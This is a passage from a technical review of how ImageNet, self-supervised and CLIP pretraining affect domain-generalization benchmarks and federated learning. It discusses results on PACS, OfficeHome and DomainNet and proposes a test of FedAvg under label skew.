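On PACS photos and on OfficeHome, the model did slightly better when it learned less from the training domains. Yu and colleagues conclude that its accuracy there comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining. This would also explain why photos were the easiest PACS domain to hold out in the federated runs that started from pretrained weights. The advantage of last-layer training disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. With one such set of weights, training only the last layer gave 43.4% on OfficeHome, compared with 57.3% for training the whole network.

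They make two recommendations:

- Compare algorithms from self-supervised or random weights.
- Test each trained model on several domains. Choosing settings by their test scores raised accuracy on one group of DomainNet domains by 0.82 points with one test domain, but by 0.53 with three.

The new starting weights changed the ranking of ten algorithms. With one set of self-supervised weights, Fishr fell from third place to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second, while SWAD stayed first. The rankings from self-supervised weights correlated better with those from random weights (0.58 and 0.60) than the ImageNet ranking did (0.26). With only ten algorithms, though, a correlation below about 0.65 can't be reliably distinguished from zero. The comparison of last-layer and full training is stronger evidence for the recommendation.

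The problem is larger for CLIP. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) searched 200 million web images of the kind used to train such models. At least 7.9% were drawings, paintings or other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. They then trained two CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, one on natural photos only and the other on a random sample of the web images. The two did about equally well on photos, but on renditions, including DomainNet's sketches and paintings, the photo-only model scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%.

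CLIP was pretrained on web images, which include sketches, so withholding DomainNet's sketches from the clients does not make sketches new to CLIP. Self-supervised pretraining on the same images would not solve this, because the model would still be trained on those styles, just without labels.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, disagree with Yu and colleagues about the remedy. They keep CLIP, which they consider the more realistic choice, and divide the test images instead. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between an image and its correct label's phrase before any further training. Images that score from 0.21 to 0.4 count as well learned in pretraining, and those from 0.15 to 0.21 as poorly learned. (They discard the lowest scores because many of those images have wrong labels, and the highest because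 the label is often written in the picture.)

Training was again centralised, with one domain held out at a time on each of five datasets. CLIPood, the best single method, scored 84.7% on the well-learned images and 57.1% on the poorly learned ones. This gap overstates the effect of pretraining, because some images are harder. A model whose training data included the test domain also scored lower on the poorly learned images (75.8% compared with 91.0%), so difficulty accounts for about 15 of the 28 points in CLIPood's gap.

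Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score on both groups, from 79.0% to 71.1% and from 48.1% to 47.0%. A federated method that beats fine-tuned CLIP on a held-out domain may therefore still score below the original pretrained model. Comparing every result with that model would show whether it does.

None of these studies shows whether a pretrained start protects against label skew on a domain that is new to both the clients and the pretraining. A direct test would compare FedAvg from random and pretrained weights at several values of α, but nobody seems to have published one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released photo-only models that would make this test possible. A federation could start from one of them, train on photos with skewed labels, and test on sketches. Hospitals would need a similar test with scans from a machine that is absent from both the pretraining data and the clients'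 data.
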